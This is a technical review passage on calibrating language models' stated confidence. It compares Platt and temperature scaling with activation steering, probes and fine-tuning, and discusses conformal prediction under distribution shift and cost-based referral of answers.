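Platt scaling needs only a list of confidences and outcomes, while steering and fine-tuning need access to a model's activations or weights. That access is worth having only if it achieves something that rescaling can't. Miao and Ungar give the clearest reason to expect that it does. They describe poorly calibrated stated confidence as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Spelled out, the argument for repairing the model internally has four premises:

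1. The activations contain information about whether the answer is right.
2. The stated confidence leaves that information out.
3. An intervention can bring the information into the stated confidence.
4. No rescaling of the stated confidence can do the same.

The conclusion is that engineers should change the computation behind the stated confidence instead of rescaling the result.

### Information that the rating leaves out

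There is good evidence that activations contain information about correctness. In Miao and Ungar's study of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's readings were on average 1.88 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the readings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.88}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx 0.91$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The information isn't equally available for every task. Subramani and colleagues found that activations improved confidence estimates for multiple-choice questions and tool calls but hardly at all for summaries.

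The stated confidence leaves out much, but not all, of this information. Miao and Ungar compared the ten directions that best predict accuracy with the ten that best predict stated confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, which is close to the 79-degree average for randomly chosen sets. However, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, well above chance, so rescaling such ratings can still produce useful confidence values.

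### Which interventions add information

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that an intervention can add information. They used a probe to control the rescaling of attention heads, which raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC from 0.665 to 0.903. Their fixed steering vector left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.667, but it may have been too weak for a fair test.

In the same study, an intervention damaged discrimination while ECE barely changed. Qwen output "yes", meaning confident, on 97.5% of the problems. When Li and colleagues rescaled heads only at the third of the six formatting tokens, almost none of these changed to "no", and ECE moved from 0.219 to 0.227. But AUROC fell from 0.665 to 0.382, which means wrong answers now tended to have higher confidence than right ones. When most confidence values are close together, small shifts can reverse their order.

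### Steering compared with rescaling

Zhao and colleagues compared steering and ablation with four post-hoc methods in four of their six combinations of model and benchmark. They fitted each post-hoc method to the stated confidence on half the questions and measured ECE on the other half. The figures for steering and ablation cover all the questions.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen |
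|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.568 | 0.507 | 0.176 | 0.555 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.302 | 0.245 | 0.021 | 0.304 |
| Platt scaling | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| Histogram binning | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.232 | 0.033 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.245 | 0.166 | 0.374 |
| Best steering | 0.020 | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.103 |

Platt scaling had a lower ECE than the best steering in all four cases. Steering had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in three, the cases where the models were wrong most of the time. It did better there because no temperature can bring a high stated confidence below 50%, a limit that Platt scaling doesn't have. On MMLU, where the models were right more often, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of all the methods. Zhao and colleagues present steering as a complement to post-hoc methods and don't claim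 that it performs best.

Zhao and colleagues also produced the steering and post-hoc figures in different ways. They chose the steering strength with the lowest ECE on the same questions they report results on, which favours steering. The advantage is probably small, because they tried only a few strengths and each benchmark has at least 3,610 questions. They also tested one method on all the questions and the other on half, but this should matter even less, since the uncorrected ECE was nearly the same either way (0.570 and 0.568 for Llama on PopQA).

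Both approaches also used labelled answers. The post-hoc methods used about 1,800 to 7,100. Steering needed correct answers for a small set of questions to compute the vector, and labels for the whole benchmark to choose the strength. Platt scaling fits two numbers and steering chooses one, so both might work with far fewer labels, but this comparison can't show which needs fewer.

The results for histogram binning look wrong. On MMLU, it raised Llama's ECE from 0.176 to 0.232, even though it had about 7,000 labelled answers. With ten equally filled bins, chance would produce errors of only 2 or 3 percentage points per bin, and bins with few answers hardly affect ECE. A large difference between the two halves of the data could explain the result, but it should have hurt Platt scaling too, so a mistake in the implementation seems more likely. Isotonic regression should also have done better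 with so much data, so the comparisons with Platt and temperature scaling are the most trustworthy.

### Low ECE from a constant forecast

A model that states its average accuracy for every answer has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE doesn't show that a correction left the model's confidence useful. The Brier score provides a check. If a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly and always states *a* as its confidence, its Brier score is

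$$\text{Brier}_{\text{constant}}=a(1-a)$$

The temperature results give an estimate of *a*. When a model is wrong most of the time but usually states a confidence above 50%, the best temperature is infinitely high, and every confidence becomes 50%. ECE is then 0.5 − *a*. For Llama on PopQA, ECE was 0.302, which implies an accuracy of 0.198. The table repeats the calculation for the three cases where the 50% floor applies and compares the constant forecast with the steering results that had the lowest ECE.

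| Model and benchmark | Estimated accuracy | Brier score, constant forecast | Brier score, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.198 | 0.159 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.196 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.255 | 0.190 | 0.199 |

Steering did not beat the constant forecast in any of these cases. By this measure, knowing only that Llama is right on about 20% of PopQA questions would have been as useful as having the steered ratings.

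Milder steering did better. At a strength of 0.5, as noted earlier, Llama had an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146 on PopQA. The part of the Brier score that comes from miscalibration can't be smaller than the square of ECE, so perfect recalibration would have lowered the score to at most

$$0.146-0.063^2\approx 0.142$$

This is clearly better than the 0.159 of a constant forecast. Zhao and colleagues chose the strength with the lowest ECE, but at that strength the ratings had lost most of their ability to separate right from wrong answers. A better method would have been to choose the strength whose ratings performed best after recalibration, and then apply Platt scaling.

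Platt scaling's low ECE could also come from a nearly constant forecast, and Zhao and colleagues don't report its Brier score. But Platt scaling can produce a constant forecast by setting its slope to zero, so with this much data it should hardly ever do worse than one. Its Brier score for Llama on NQOpen should therefore be about 0.190 or lower, compared with 0.199 for steering. On PopQA, either Platt scaling of the original ratings or Platt scaling of the mildly steered ones could do best.

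Like a post-hoc method, steering seems to have improved calibration on MMLU without improving discrimination. Subtracting the square of ECE from Llama's Brier score leaves 0.236 before steering and 0.237 after. This is a rough check, because the subtraction removes all the miscalibration only if the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same at every confidence level.

### Comparing methods after the same recalibration

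In a more informative test, Nikas and colleagues applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression to the original, steered and fine-tuned models, then compared models that had received the same correction. If an intervention's advantage disappears after correction, rescaling could have produced the same gain. If the advantage remains, it must come from better answers or a better ranking of them.

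For token-probability confidence, steering along an ambiguity direction kept its advantage in AUC-EURO in only one of seven models, Llama 3.3 70B. The gains from fine-tuning persisted in more models, with a similar pattern in all seven. This held for both ordinary LoRA and DART, which limits how far fine-tuning can move activations outside the ambiguity directions. Post-hoc correction often improved the fine-tuned models further, although the two gains were not always additive.

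This is evidence that fixed steering doesn't add new information, but it is only weak evidence for targeted repair. Ordinary LoRA doesn't use the ambiguity directions, so the lasting gain doesn't depend on having located them. In addition, the argument for internal repair is about stated confidence, where the gains were smaller. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote its confidence as a number, steering hardly changed its AUC-EURO, and DART improved that score on MMLU but not on TruthfulQA.

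Fine-tuning also complicates the use of AUC-EURO. Subramani and colleagues designed the measure to compare different confidence estimates for the same answers, but fine-tuning changes the answers. A constant forecast scores 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.80 at 80% accuracy. A model can therefore raise its AUC-EURO by answering more questions correctly, even if it gets no better at identifying its mistakes.

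The figures before recalibration show why every such comparison should include a constant forecast. On AmbigQA, the original Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC-EURO of 0.540. Steering raised this to 0.599 and DART to 0.778. The original model got 42.6% of the answers exactly right, and stating 42.6% confidence every time would have scored 0.753. The steered model's confidence was therefore much less useful than this constant forecast. The constant would also have matched about nine-tenths of DART's improvement without using any information about individual answers.

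### The missing comparison with the probe alone

Li and colleagues overstate the limits of uniform rescaling when they claim it can't lower some confidences and raise others, since a temperature above 1 does both. But no function of the stated confidence can separate right and wrong answers that share the same value.

However, this doesn't establish that engineers should intervene, because a calibrated probe can supply the extra information without changing the model. Any intervention that relies on a probe should therefore have to outperform the probe alone.

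Miao and Ungar had such an estimate, the corrected accuracy prediction that sets their steering strength. They compared the steered ratings with uncorrected token probabilities, unsteered ratings, and a prompting method called SteerConf. They did not compare the steered ratings with the corrected prediction or with unsteered ratings corrected post hoc.

It isn't obvious whether the steered rating or the probe's prediction would do better. The steering strength is right only on average, so the steered rating can miss its target on a particular question and be worse than the prediction. But steering shifts the model's rating without completely replacing it. If two questions have the same target but the model would have rated one higher, some of that difference may remain, and it could contain information that the probe missed.

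Li and colleagues leave a similar gap, because they report their probe's AUROC only on the training problems and use it to choose a layer. The probe estimates the probability *p* that a "yes" is wrong, so 1 − *p* is a confidence score for each "yes". If the probe's AUROC on the test problems is also about 0.90, rescaling the attention heads adds nothing to discrimination. The probe's AUROC could be lower, because training adjusted 128 coefficients in Qwen using right and wrong answers, and these coefficients may capture information that the probe lacks.

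This study also has no post-hoc baseline. After the intervention, Qwen's ECE was still 0.117, or 0.092 in the best version. Platt scaling the original confidence would probably have given a lower ECE without changing AUROC. Applying Platt scaling after the intervention might have given both a low ECE and an AUROC above 0.90.

The closest available evidence comes from Subramani and colleagues, who compared probes with post-hoc methods but not with interventions. The table gives their average AUC-EURO results on six models for the uncorrected token probability, kernel regression on that probability, and a probe on a late layer. The high-stakes rows cover decisions where trusting a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as discarding a right one.

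| Task | Uncorrected | Rescaled | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all decisions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| MMLU, high stakes | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Tool calls, all decisions | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Tool calls, high stakes | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Averaged over all decisions, rescaling alone provided about two-thirds of the total gain on MMLU and three-quarters on tool calls. For high-stakes tool calls, it provided only a quarter. Rejecting most high-stakes calls is already a good policy, so the remaining gain depends on finding the few that are safe to run. Extra information from the activations, whether from a probe or an intervention, is most valuable for these decisions.

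### When users see only the model's words

Users often see only what the model writes, so a well-calibrated number in a log file doesn't help someone who reads "I am certain" in a chat window. Supporters of intervention can cite this as a good reason to change the text, but in both experiments with probes, a short program could have made that change.

In Li and colleagues' method, software can already insert the formatting tokens between the answer and the confidence rating, and it could also write "no" whenever the probe estimates at least a 50% chance of error. In Miao and Ungar's method, a program could report the probe's estimate and skip the separate rating run.

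The case for steering is stronger when the model expresses confidence throughout its answer. A post-hoc correction that replaces only one number could leave the reader with a page of firm medical advice followed by "confidence: 40%". Ji and colleagues' steering method changes the wording itself. Alternatively, the model could be given the probe's estimate and asked to rewrite its answer to match. Rewriting requires generating a second full response, while steering takes almost no extra computation once the system has decided how strongly to steer. An experiment could compare how well readers judge the reliability of each version, and how often each method introduces new errors.

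An internal change might also matter when the model acts on its own confidence, for example when deciding whether to look something up. But a program could insert the probe's estimate into the text the model reads before deciding. Experiments would again have to test whether the model uses the estimate properly.

### How to make the comparison fair

A fair experiment would apply the same final correction, such as Platt scaling, to every version of the confidence score, so that differences in calibration don't hide differences in the information the scores contain. The comparisons below would then separately test the claims that the argument for internal repair combines.

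| Confidence score, after Platt scaling | Compared with | What a better Brier score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | Constant forecast | The model's ratings help separate right answers from wrong ones |
| Probe's estimate | Original stated confidence | The activations contain information that the ratings leave out |
| Stated confidence with fixed steering | Original stated confidence | Steering brings out some of that information |
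| Stated confidence with a probe-controlled intervention | Probe's estimate | Intervening adds something to reading the activations |

The Brier score is suitable here only if every version rates the same answers, because a model could otherwise get a better score by giving answers that are easier to judge. Researchers can ensure this by intervening after the model has answered, as Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues do. If an intervention changes the answers, they should also report accuracy and count the harm from wrong and withheld answers over all questions. AUROC would show whether an improvement comes from the ranking, and EURO at the threshold that matters for the intended use would show whether it affects decisions.

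The experiment also needs three separate sets of questions: one for finding directions and training probes, one for choosing settings and fitting the final correction, and one for the reported results. For MMLU, Nikas and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,000 questions from a separate training collection, used the validation questions to choose settings and fit the post-hoc methods, and reported results on the test questions.

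TruthfulQA gave them only 684 usable questions, too few for this, so they divided the questions into ten parts. They chose the settings and fitted the post-hoc methods on nine parts, tested on the tenth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. They repeated this procedure 20 times. Zhao and colleagues could use the same approach to choose a steering strength without using the test answers.

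Each method should also get the same number of labelled answers from the same source. In the TruthfulQA test, the post-hoc methods learned from TruthfulQA answers, while Nikas and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on MMLU questions. Repeating the comparison with 50, 500 and 5,000 labels would show whether the best method depends on how many labels are available. Labels used to choose a layer or a steering strength should count towards the total.

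Two further checks would guard against chance results. Nikas and colleagues compared their ambiguity directions with 20 random ones, which shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the activations in any direction. They also used paired permutation tests, which swap the two methods' results on a random subset of questions, recalculate the difference between the methods, and repeat this thousands of times. If random swaps rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Because they ran nine of these tests for each model, method and type of confidence, they used a stricter threshold for significance.

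## What happens when the data, prompt or model changes

Every correction described so far is fitted to past answers. Testing it on more questions from the same benchmark doesn't show whether it will still work after the users, the prompt or the model changes.

A confidence score *s* depends on the question *x*, the prompt *u* around it and the model *m*, so $s=g_m(x,u)$. A post-hoc method estimates the share of correct answers at each score, and that share can change for four reasons.

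| What changes | Example | What the engineer can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | A hospital calibrates an assistant on questions about adults, then opens it to the children's ward | Old labelled answers, with more weight on those that resemble the new questions |
| Which answers are correct | A regulator halves the recommended dose of a drug | Labels on topics that the new rule doesn't affect |
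| The prompt | A developer rewords the request for a confidence rating | The questions and their correct answers, after running the model on them again |
| The model | A company compresses the model to save memory | The questions and their correct answers, after running the compressed model on them |

Statisticians call a change in the questions alone covariate shift, and a change in which answers are correct concept shift. Concept shift is the hardest to notice, because the prompts and confidence scores look the same. Correcting for a new prompt or model takes little work if the test has an answer key, but someone has to grade free-text answers again.

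### When only reviewed answers have outcomes

In many deployments, the engineer learns whether an answer was right only if someone checked it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence. A pharmacist reviews the 20 that look odd and finds 10 wrong. Another 4 of the 80 unreviewed answers are also wrong. Accuracy is therefore 50% on the reviewed answers but 86% on all 100. Platt scaling fitted to the reviewed answers would lower the model's confidence to about 50%, which is far too low for the full set. If the engineer instead counts every answer without a complaint as correct, the estimated accuracy will tend to be too high.

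The usual remedy is to review a random share of the other answers and weight each review by how unlikely it was:

$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in R}1/\pi_i}$$

Here *R* is the set of reviewed answers and $\pi_i$ is the probability that answer *i* gets reviewed. If the pharmacist checks all 20 of the odd answers and a random tenth of the rest, each of those 8 random reviews counts ten times, and the estimate averages 86%. Weighting can't correct for answers that have no chance of being reviewed. Probes and steering strengths have the same problem when engineers fit them to reviewed answers.

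### Rescaled scores on new questions

A change in the questions can ruin a rescaling even if the model is exactly as accurate on every topic as before. Take the earlier model that stated 90% confidence throughout but was right on 20% of law questions and 90% of geography questions, so that the best correction for an even mix was 55%. If nine in ten later questions are about law, accuracy at that score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 27%, so the corrected confidence is 28 points too high. In general, for topics *g*:

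$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid s)=\sum_g\Pr(g\mid s)\,\Pr(\text{right}\mid s,g)$$

Rescaling learns only the left-hand side. Covariate shift alters the first factor on the right, and concept shift alters the second.

Before the current language models existed, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large comparison of uncertainty methods on classification tasks whose test data differed from the training data (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*). They concluded that traditional post-hoc calibration fell short under this shift, while some methods that average over several models held up better.

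For language models, how much a correction degrades depends on how different the new questions are from those used to fit it. In a mild case, Shen and colleagues fitted a single temperature to 56 MMLU subjects and applied it to the remaining one. This achieved about 70% of the reduction in ECE that fitting on that subject's own labels would have achieved.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests larger changes with a method that learns from agreement between answers, without needing to know which are correct. When the languages of the mathematics problems changed between calibration and testing, its best version had an average ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for uncorrected token probabilities. A simpler version that relies on the token probability was well calibrated on familiar data, but it did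 worse than no correction when calibrated on one mathematics dataset and tested on another. This is probably because the relationship between token probability and agreement differs between datasets.

Changing the model can also make a fitted correction useless. Mattei and Loureiro cite evidence that step-by-step reasoning, like reinforcement learning, damages the calibration a model has after pre-training. The rescaling must therefore be refitted when a reasoning mode is switched on, even if the questions stay the same.

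### How far coverage can fall

Conformal prediction loses its coverage guarantee when new data are not exchangeable with the calibration data. In the earlier example, coverage was 95% on easy questions and 45% on hard ones, and it averaged 90% because only a tenth of the questions were hard. If half the new questions are hard, coverage falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 70%, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%.

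Coverage can fall just as far when the questions and the trained weights stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the settings used to run eight small open models. They combined four temperatures with three levels of quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. The table shows average coverage, against a target of 0.90, when the models were deployed at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5.

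| Benchmark | Calibrated at the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On MobileActions, a test of phone commands, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. On DBpedia-14, a text classification task, average coverage under mismatched settings varied by model, from 0.795 to 0.946.

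Lowering the temperature after calibration can make the prediction set miss the correct answer. Suppose calibration at a temperature of 1 gives a threshold of 0.80, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. If a question's four answers have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01, and the set contains only the first. If the second answer is correct, the set no longer includes it.

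Nine of the eleven mismatched settings differed in temperature, so these averages mostly reflect temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that quantization is also enough to cause the problem. But their quantization experiment fixed the deployment temperature and let the calibration temperature vary, so it doesn't isolate the effect of quantization. Separating the two effects matters because they need different fixes. An engineer with access to the logits can compute the scores at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature the model uses to write its answers. She can't undo quantization this way, so she has to calibrate the quantized model separately.

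If the settings may change without notice, one can calibrate under each possible setting and use the highest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this keeps the coverage guarantee under each of those settings. It restored the target coverage for nearly every model and benchmark, but made the prediction sets larger. Pooling the calibration scores from all the settings gave a coverage of only 0.686 on MMLU-Pro, because a pooled threshold guarantees coverage only on average across settings.

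### Reweighting the calibration set

Weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee under covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). It gives each calibration question a weight for how much more common such questions are in deployment:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}$$

The threshold for a new question *x* is then the lowest score at which the calibration questions at or below it carry enough of the total weight:

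$$\hat q(x)=\min\Bigl\{t:\ \frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le t}w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)+w(x)}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\Bigr\}$$

With equal weights, this is the ordinary threshold. If the new question's weight is more than a fraction α of the total, no score qualifies and the set contains every possible answer.

Suppose the calibration set has 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and half the new questions are hard. Each easy question gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each hard one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The ten hard questions now count as much as the other ninety together, so the threshold is less certain. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size:

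$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{100^2}{278}=36$$

The method needs the weights but not the correct answers to the new questions. An engineer can estimate the weights from unlabelled prompts by training a classifier to distinguish new prompts from calibration prompts. If the training data contains equal numbers of each, a prompt gets a weight of *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the probability the classifier assigns to it being new.

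Estimating the weights is difficult for text. If the classifier can separate old and new inputs perfectly, because of a form letter or a new product name, the weights become zero or infinite. The engineer can restrict the classifier to a few features, such as topic and language, but the weights then correct only for changes in those features. Weighted conformal prediction also assumes that the prompt, the model and the correct answer to any given input haven't changed. If a recommended drug dose is revised, for example, even perfect weights can't correct for the change.

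### Adjusting as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès took a different approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method makes no assumption about what changes, but it has to observe the correct answer after each question. It starts with the target error rate α and adjusts the rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses to compute the next threshold:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

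Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which matches the target of one miss in ten.

Because the adjustments can't push $\alpha_t$ far outside the range from 0 to 1, the errors must balance out over time:

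$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

In the example, the miss rate is certain to be within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 questions and within 0.9 points after 10,000. This holds even if someone chooses the questions to cause as many misses as possible. A larger step size makes the method react faster but also makes the sets fluctuate more.

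The guarantee covers only the long-run average. A system that listed every answer for 90% of the questions and none for the rest would meet a 10% miss-rate target. Missing feedback is a bigger problem. If reviewers catch only half the misses and the system counts the others as hits, the method will hold the *observed* miss rate at 10% while the real rate is 20%. The method therefore suits tasks where the outcome always arrives, such as predicting tomorrow's demand, better than medical questions that nobody follows up.

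### Factuality filters under stress

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deletes claims until the rest of an answer is probably true. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this filter works when conditions change. In RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), the model receives reference documents along with the question. The researchers used biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, and measured how often every claim left in an answer was true.

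One test calibrated the filter on the GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand, then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on mathematics. With some entailment-based scores, which measure whether the reference text supports a claim, the filter appeared robust to the change, but it achieved this by deleting many more true claims. The apparent robustness also didn't hold consistently for two other small models.

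In a harder test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones written by GPT-5 nano. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose, partly because an answer with even one remaining false claim is not fully correct. If a filter has a 90% chance of catching each false claim, independently of the others, it catches all five in an answer only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

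They then added false claims to the calibration set. When a quarter of the test claims were false, the filter fell far below its target if 10% of the calibration claims were false, but met it if 25% or 50% were. At those higher levels, however, many more answers came out empty. Recalibration can restore the guarantee, but it can't make the scores better at separating convincing falsehoods from true claims.

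### A vector that transfers is not a calibrated vector

In one of the clearest cases of transfer for an internal method, Miao and Ungar built steering vectors from mathematics problems alone and applied them to three other benchmarks. The table shows each model's average stated confidence, in percent, at different steering strengths.

| Model and benchmark | −0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
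| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 3.6 | 18.7 | 56.6 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 6.0 | 24.2 | 57.5 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 5.6 | 21.9 | 57.7 | 75.7 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 8.1 | 33.8 | 74.7 | 86.4 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 10.8 | 41.0 | 75.3 | 85.0 |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 12.9 | 43.2 | 73.5 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 58.3 | 64.0 | 66.3 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 52.7 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 64.3 |
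| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 52.2 | 59.6 | 61.6 | 62.9 |

The direction isn't specific to mathematics, though it moved Qwen's stated confidence by only about 11 points over the whole range. The table also shows why controlling confidence is different from calibrating it. At a strength of 0.5, Llama's stated confidence was about 57% on all three benchmarks. That is calibrated only if its accuracy is also about 57% on each, and the vector does nothing to ensure that.

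Miao and Ungar's full method sets the strength for each question, so it could adapt to a new benchmark. To do so, the probe must still predict accuracy, the isotonic correction must still fit the probe's output, and each strength must still produce the same stated confidence as it did on the validation questions. They report calibration errors only for MATH, so their results don't show whether these conditions hold on other data.

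There is reason to doubt the last one. Without steering, Llama's average stated confidence on MMLU was 48.5% in one of their experiments and 18.7% in another, so some other detail of the set-up must have moved it by about 30 points.

Vectors from base models also worked on the instruction-tuned versions, but the same strength had a different effect. In the base version of Llama on MATH, a strength of −0.25 lowered stated confidence by 8 points and −0.50 lowered it by 16. In the instruction-tuned version, a vector from the base model lowered it by 2 points at −0.25 and by 49 at −0.50. An engineer who kept the old strengths after such an update could therefore get a much smaller or much larger drop in confidence than intended.

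Other vectors transfer less well. When Nikas and colleagues steered models along the ambiguity directions they had found, calibration improved only sporadically on MMLU and TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues' vector did not work outside Phi-2. Weight changes have transferred better so far. Nikas and colleagues fine-tuned models on MMLU questions, and the gains in token-probability calibration carried over to TruthfulQA. Both tests use multiple-choice questions, so this shows transfer to new content in a familiar format.

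### Shared circuits with different effects

Zhao and colleagues found that largely the same components raise stated confidence on different benchmarks. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, eight components were among the ten most important for all three benchmarks tested (PopQA, MMLU and NQOpen). In Llama 3.2, seven were.

They repeated the search with Qwen on PopQA, using three other wordings of the request for a confidence rating. The last column shows how far *D*, the model's preference for high ratings over low ones, fell when the correct answer replaced the model's wrong one.

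| Request for confidence | Top-ten components shared with the original | Average fall in *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 10 | 7.07 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | 8 | 10.63 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | 7 | 3.75 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | 6 | 3.35 |

The components overlap between wordings, but the size of the effect differs by a factor of three. The steering vector is the average difference in these components' outputs between the same two kinds of prompt, so a strength that suits one wording may be far too strong or too weak for another.

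In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, PopQA and NQOpen shared nine of their top ten components, but mean ablation of the top ten cut ECE from 0.647 to 0.155 on PopQA and hardly helped on NQOpen. Knowing where confidence arises is therefore not enough to predict what an intervention there will do on new data.

Steering was more stable. In the six combinations of the smaller models and benchmarks, using a strength of 0.6 everywhere would have raised ECE by at most 0.034 above the result with the best strength for each. The strength may therefore not need tuning for every new set of questions. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a vector computed on one benchmark works on another.

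### Are internal signals more stable than output scores?

One argument for internal methods is that a model's activations reflect something general about how it judges its answers, while its output scores depend on wording and format. If so, a correction based on activations should keep working after changes that break Platt scaling. Zhao and colleagues argue that the shared components are evidence of a stable mechanism inside the model, and Miao and Ungar describe the confidence direction as a general-purpose feature.

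Both findings concern *stated confidence*, where stability can be a weakness. The circuit that Zhao and colleagues found responds in nearly the same way to true and false replacements for the model's answer. If a mechanism raises confidence on every benchmark regardless of truth, the calibration error will be small where the model is usually right and large where it is usually wrong. The argument depends on a signal whose relationship to *correctness* stays the same.

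*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that dispersion, a measure of how widely a model's internal vectors are spread out, tracks accuracy when the data changes. On three datasets very different from those of the main experiments, groups of questions with a higher share of right answers had higher average dispersion in three Llama models. The absolute values are harder to use. In one set of results, the 8-billion-parameter model had a dispersion of 0.089 for groups with only right answers and 0.081 for groups that were half right. The 1-billion-parameter model had 0.194 and 0.192, a difference about as large as the statistical error. These are also averages over groups, so they are weak evidence of whether a single answer is right.

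Probes trained to detect errors have done less well when the data changes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025) that such probes failed to generalise across datasets, and concluded that models have no universal internal code for truthfulness. Subramani and colleagues evaluated their probes on the same three tasks they used for training, so their gains over rescaling don't show whether the probes would work on other tasks.

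Both kinds of signal necessarily miss some changes. If a regulator revises a dose after the model's training ends and the prompt does not include the new dose, the activations contain no information about the revision, so a probe will be as confident in the outdated answer as the model is.

The claim that internal signals are more stable is therefore unproven. The evidence so far shows that some components and directions recur, but not that their relationship to accuracy stays the same. To settle it, researchers would fit a correction *f* to each signal on dataset A, fit another on dataset B, and compare both on fresh questions from B:

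$$\text{Excess}=\text{Brier}_B(f_A)-\text{Brier}_B(f_B)$$

The excess comes from using an outdated correction. Researchers should compute it for Platt scaling of the stated confidence, Platt scaling of the token probability, a probe, and a steered rating, using the same number of labels for each. If internal signals are more stable, the probe and the steered rating should have a clearly smaller excess.

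A small excess alone doesn't show that the probe is useful, because a signal that can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones can also have a small excess. For example, if a model always states its accuracy on dataset A as its confidence, its excess is the squared difference between its accuracies on A and B, which is zero when the two match. The probe should therefore also have a lower Brier score on B than the other signals, and AUROC would show whether it still ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

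The datasets should differ in one respect at a time. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) provides a useful design. One of its tests moves from general instructions to multiple-choice questions, which changes both content and format, while another moves between PopQA and TriviaQA, which changes only the questions because both ask for short free-form answers. Researchers could add a reworded prompt, a quantized copy of the model and an instruction-tuned version to the same experiment. A probe might well work on new questions but fail after a model update, because the update changes the activations that the probe takes as input.

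## Choosing a method where errors are costly

An organisation that uses a language model for medical, legal or financial work has to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person. Correcting the model's confidence is worthwhile if the improvement in those decisions is worth more than the correction costs to build and maintain. Choosing a method therefore starts with working out how much harm each mistake would do.

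### What a correction is worth

Suppose an accepted error costs 50 and a referral to a human reviewer costs 5. If an answer has a probability *e* of being wrong, accepting it costs 50*e* on average, so referral is cheaper when

$$50e>5\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e>0.10$$

The system should therefore send the reviewer every answer with a calibrated confidence below 90%. The table shows the results of this rule for 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, if the reviewer corrects every error.

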